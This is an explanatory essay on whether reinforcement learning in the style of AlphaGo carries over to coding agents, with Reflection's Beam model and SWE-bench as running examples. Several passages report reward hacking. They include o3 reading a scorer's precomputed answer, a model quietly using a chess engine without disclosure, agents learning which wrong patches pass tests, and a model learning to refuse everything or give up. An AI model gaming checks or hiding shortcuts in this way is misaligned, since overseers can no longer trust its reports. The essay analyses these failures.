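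In 2025 AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, found a new way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The German mathematician Volker Strassen had shown in 1969 how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones.

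Hassabis describes this as AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". The comparison is reasonable, since a search with a reliable evaluator found something that people had missed for decades. But AlphaEvolve improves programs and doesn't retrain the language models during the search. It supports Antonoglou's case only if "reinforcement learning" means anything that learns by trial and error, which is how he uses the term.

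Saving one multiplication compounds, because programmers can split large matrices into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. For very large n-by-n matrices, the number of operations then grows roughly as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians already had theoretical methods with a lower exponent, about 2.37.

AlphaEvolve's method is still better evidence of discovery than Move 37. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra, whereas the value of a Go move depends on another program's evaluation.

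### What Hassabis and Silver conclude

Hassabis has a higher standard for creativity than finding a new strategy. He calls Move 37 a glimpse of what AI could do, but says true invention would mean creating a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". None of the results above meets that standard, because people chose the game or the mathematical question. Training a system directly to meet it would also be hard, because no one has an automatic test for whether a new game deserves centuries of study, as there is for who won a game of Go.

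Silver concludes instead that systems should rely less on people. In the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, he, Antonoglou and their co-authors wrote that human data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build such a system. According to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), the company had no product as of June 2026.

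Antonoglou shares Silver's enthusiasm for reinforcement learning, but his company starts with a base model. AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Silver's approach, though it had the exact rules of Go and a clear winner in every game. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve build on language models, which favours Antonoglou's approach for now. Human data may still limit what such systems can eventually do, but they have already found things that people didn't know.

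## Does the lesson carry over to software?

Antonoglou expects AI to master work on computers well before it masters robotics. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the digital world is messy and noisy but "still contained", because developers control the environment. Coding agents are language models that read, write, run and test code over many steps. With a reward model replacing AlphaGo's value network, these agents are a natural place to look for another Move 37.

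In Go, AlphaGo had three things that a coding agent may lack: a perfect simulator, an exact reward, and an endless supply of opponents of the right strength.

### The simulator

Software comes closest to Go in this respect. An agent can copy a project into a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), change the code, run it, see exactly what happens and throw the copy away, whereas a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

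Reflection relied on this to train Beam, the coding and agent model it released in October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games before its 100–0 win. A coding attempt and a game of Go are very different units, but a well-funded company can clearly give a coding agent a lot of practice.

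A sandbox, though, doesn't contain the program's real users, most of the outside systems it connects to, or what the engineers know but never wrote down. Antonoglou told Turing Post that this missing context is still one of the main limits on coding agents. Both players in Go can see the whole board, but a coding agent may "fix" odd behaviour without knowing that a customer depends on it.

Reflection's first product, a coding agent called Asimov, was an attempt to solve this problem. According to AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding*, several agents searched large amounts of material, and another agent combined what they found and reasoned about it.

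### The reward

Misha Laskin, Reflection's other co-founder and its chief executive, told Kosner that in systems like AlphaGo, where the reward is clear, "reinforcement learning works like magic". He thinks most real tasks have no clear reward. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, a 2024 podcast episode, he said this was perhaps the key difference between Go and language models. He said it applies even to code, because a program can pass its unit tests (small automatic checks of its parts) and still be wrong.

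It doesn't take very bad tests to cause trouble. Suppose an agent writes 100 candidate patches for a bug, and 10 of them are right. The tests pass every right patch and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 4.5 wrong patches pass on average, along with the 10 right ones, so 4.5 of the 14.5 that pass, or about 31%, are wrong. In general, if a share r of the patches is right and the tests pass a share f of the wrong ones, the share of passing patches that are wrong is

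(1 − r) · f / (r + (1 − r) · f)

With f still at 5%, the result depends heavily on how rare right patches are:

| Right patches | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |

The last row uses the odds that people quote for Move 37. If a good solution were that rare, the tests would pass about 500 wrong patches for every right one. To get the share of wrong patches among those that pass down to 10%, the tests could pass only about 1 in every 90,000 wrong patches. So tests good enough for routine bugs can be useless for finding rare, surprising solutions like Move 37.

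Training against the tests can lower or raise the share of passing patches that are wrong. Suppose training doubles the number of right patches, from 10 to 20 in 100. If the tests still pass 5% of the wrong ones, the wrong share falls to 17%. But training rewards a wrong patch that passes as much as a right one, so the agent may also learn which kinds of wrong patch pass, such as those that handle only the cases the tests check. Earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. If the tests now pass 20% of the wrong patches, 16 wrong patches pass along with the 20 right ones, and the wrong share rises to 44%. The pass rate also rises, from 14.5% to 36%, which looks like progress.

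A learned reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Laskin, who led the training of reward models for Google's Gemini, said an agent soon gets smart enough to find its reward model's flaws. He gave the example of a chatbot that could learn to refuse everything because its reward model had seen only good refusals. He also said there is no point in planning ten moves ahead if your judgement is bad at every move. AlphaGo's value network made mistakes too, but the results of real games kept correcting it during training.

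Antonoglou gave Marshall an example from Beam. Reflection wanted short answers, so it penalised the model for the number of tokens (pieces of text) it used. He said that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that solving a task scores 1 and a normal attempt incurs a penalty of 0.2. On a task the model solves 60% of the time, trying scores 0.4 on average. On one it solves 10% of the time, trying scores −0.1, while giving up immediately incurs almost no penalty. The model therefore learns to give up on the tasks it most needs to practise. Antonoglou said Reflection avoided this by doing a great deal of reinforcement learning, after which a model can both solve the task and stay brief.

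### How often do coding agents cheat?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on a broader set of software tasks. In one attempt, it searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

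*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But cheating hasn't disappeared, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) describes telling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess. A chess engine was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 games without ever disclosing this. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of 5 games.

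Five games is a small sample, but the change is too big to be luck, so at least some of the cheating came from an ambiguous instruction. The chess instruction was easy to fix because one definition settled what Hoang wanted, but a request to "make the checkout page more reliable" leaves far more open to interpretation.

### Telling a good surprise from a bug

AlphaGo's team at first thought Move 37 was an error. AlphaGo went on to win the game, which at least showed that the move wasn't a blunder, so the team didn't have to settle the question by argument. Years later, a stronger program could evaluate the same position and support the choice.

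Suppose a coding agent deletes a lock, a piece of code that stops two processes from changing the same data at once. All the tests pass and the program runs faster. The agent may have noticed that the lock was unnecessary, or the program may corrupt a customer's records the first time two requests arrive at once. Unlike a game of Go, software has no end point at which the result is scored. A year without trouble is some evidence that the deletion was good, but by then engineers will have changed much of the surrounding code.

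Human review, the usual safeguard, has the opposite weakness, because reviewers tend to reject what looks wrong to them. Move 37 looked wrong to nearly every expert who saw it, so an agent that learns to please reviewers would learn to avoid moves like it. Tests written with one solution in mind can have the same effect, because they may fail a correct patch that works differently.

Some programming is more like Go. If the task is to make a sorting routine faster without changing its output, a developer can measure the speed and often check the output thoroughly, sometimes with a mathematical proof. AlphaEvolve's matrix method came from a problem of this kind. Surprising solutions to such problems are much more likely to be accepted than those in ordinary product work, where nobody has written down exactly what the program should do.

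### Practice of the right difficulty

In self-play, a Go program's opponent improves as fast as the program. Coding agents have usually practised on bugs that people reported and fixed, so the supply is limited and many of the bugs are too easy or too hard.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a model make its own exercises. The model plays two roles:

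1. As the bug-maker, it explores a real project, works out how to run the tests, and breaks some of the code. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug.
2. Automatic checks throw out exercises that don't work, for example because the bug breaks nothing.
3. As the solver, it gets the broken code, along with the test changes in reverse as a description of what the code should do, and tries to repair it.
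4. The solver earns a reward for a repair that passes. The bug-maker does best with bugs that the solver can fix, but only occasionally.
5. Failed repairs can become new exercises, which contain more complicated bugs.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two tests that use real problems from software projects. The model also did better throughout than the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. The result is impressive because both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the solver never saw a problem described that way during self-play.

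It is still a long way from AlphaGo Zero. People wrote the projects and most of their tests, and the model practised repairing code that had once worked, rather than designing anything new. The same model also makes the bugs and fixes them, so it never practises fixing kinds of bugs that it doesn't make. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests that such gaps can last.

Other developers build more exercises for their models to train on. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company greatly increased the number of these training environments, and that its coding model kept improving with more training. The model also learned to work for longer on hard problems, but Cognition's staff found when using it that it overthought and checked its own work too much.

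Longer tasks also raise the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. AlphaGo's self-play training got around this by playing more than a million games. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps and then get a single pass or fail. When more steps share one result, it takes more attempts to find out which ones mattered, and each attempt takes longer. Antonoglou told Turing Post that the most important question in reinforcement learning is how to scale it, and specifically how to assign credit correctly when an agent takes "many, many steps".

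### His forecasts, and the test that wore out

In January 2025, Zhan asked Antonoglou when AI would pass 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and runs tests on its patch. Antonoglou expected 50% in one to three years and 90% in three to five.

Neither of them said which version of SWE-bench they meant. The original has 2,294 problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of 500. If he meant Verified, his first forecast was out of date before the episode came out, because OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024. He may have meant the original, since the best agents' scores given in the 2024 episode with Laskin were only in the teens, which fits that test.

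Developers mostly went on to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasts can be checked against those scores. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives 74.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Antonoglou's forecast was much too cautious. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 21 months before the earliest date his forecast allowed for 90%.

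By then, the score meant less than he could have expected. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, for two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could partly remember the answers. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse, because if a test accepts only one of several correct patches, a model that remembers the original fix has a big advantage over one that works out its own.

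Antonoglou had said he was cautious because agents would need to become reliable first, but they reached the scores before they became reliable.

### Still only sometimes

Antonoglou's main complaint about agents in January 2025 was that "sometimes they get it, sometimes they don't". A demonstration might work once in two tries, or once in ten, and the rest of the time the agent got lost. He contrasted this with AlphaGo Master's unbeaten run online.

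Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades a patch on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines real work inside the company. When staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

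These agents are vastly better than those of early 2025, in that they attempt much harder work. Agents become reliable at one kind of task, but people then give them harder ones, so it is still fair to say that they "sometimes" succeed at the limit of their abilities. AlphaGo never faced this problem because the Go board stayed the same size.

Trying many times helps only if something can pick out the right attempt, as AI Engineer notes in its summary of a 2025 talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery of Reflection. If an imperfect test makes that choice, the chance that the chosen attempt is right depends on the test's error rates and on how many of the attempts are correct.

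### Reflection's change of plan

When Antonoglou and Laskin founded Reflection in 2024, they planned to focus on reinforcement learning, applying it to open base models that others had trained. But there were too few strong Western open models, and Antonoglou told Turing Post that Meta's Llama 4 was a disappointment. Chinese open models were much better, but Kosner writes that Reflection couldn't credibly sell one to governments and regulated companies. The company raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train its own.

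*Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Reflection trained Beam. The company had set out to bet on reinforcement learning, but it also had to build an imitation stage first. For that stage, it spent under four weeks training Beam Base on 23.8 trillion tokens from the public web and commercial sources, including a lot of code. A middle stage then improved the model's reasoning and let it handle longer inputs, and four weeks of reinforcement learning followed.

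Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The model has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. By Reflection's own measurements, it does some tasks better than GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open model, with a quarter to a third of the computing power. It trails the top open models on coding tests, according to Pogorelec (2026). Deutscher ranks free models in general below closed ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says a larger model is already in training.

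Beam is a respectable first model and evidence that Reflection can run reinforcement learning at a very large scale. Its benchmark scores can't show whether that training produced anything new. To find out, someone would have to give Beam and Beam Base many attempts at the same hard problems, as Yue and colleagues did with smaller models, and then check by hand whether the patches that only Beam produced were correct.
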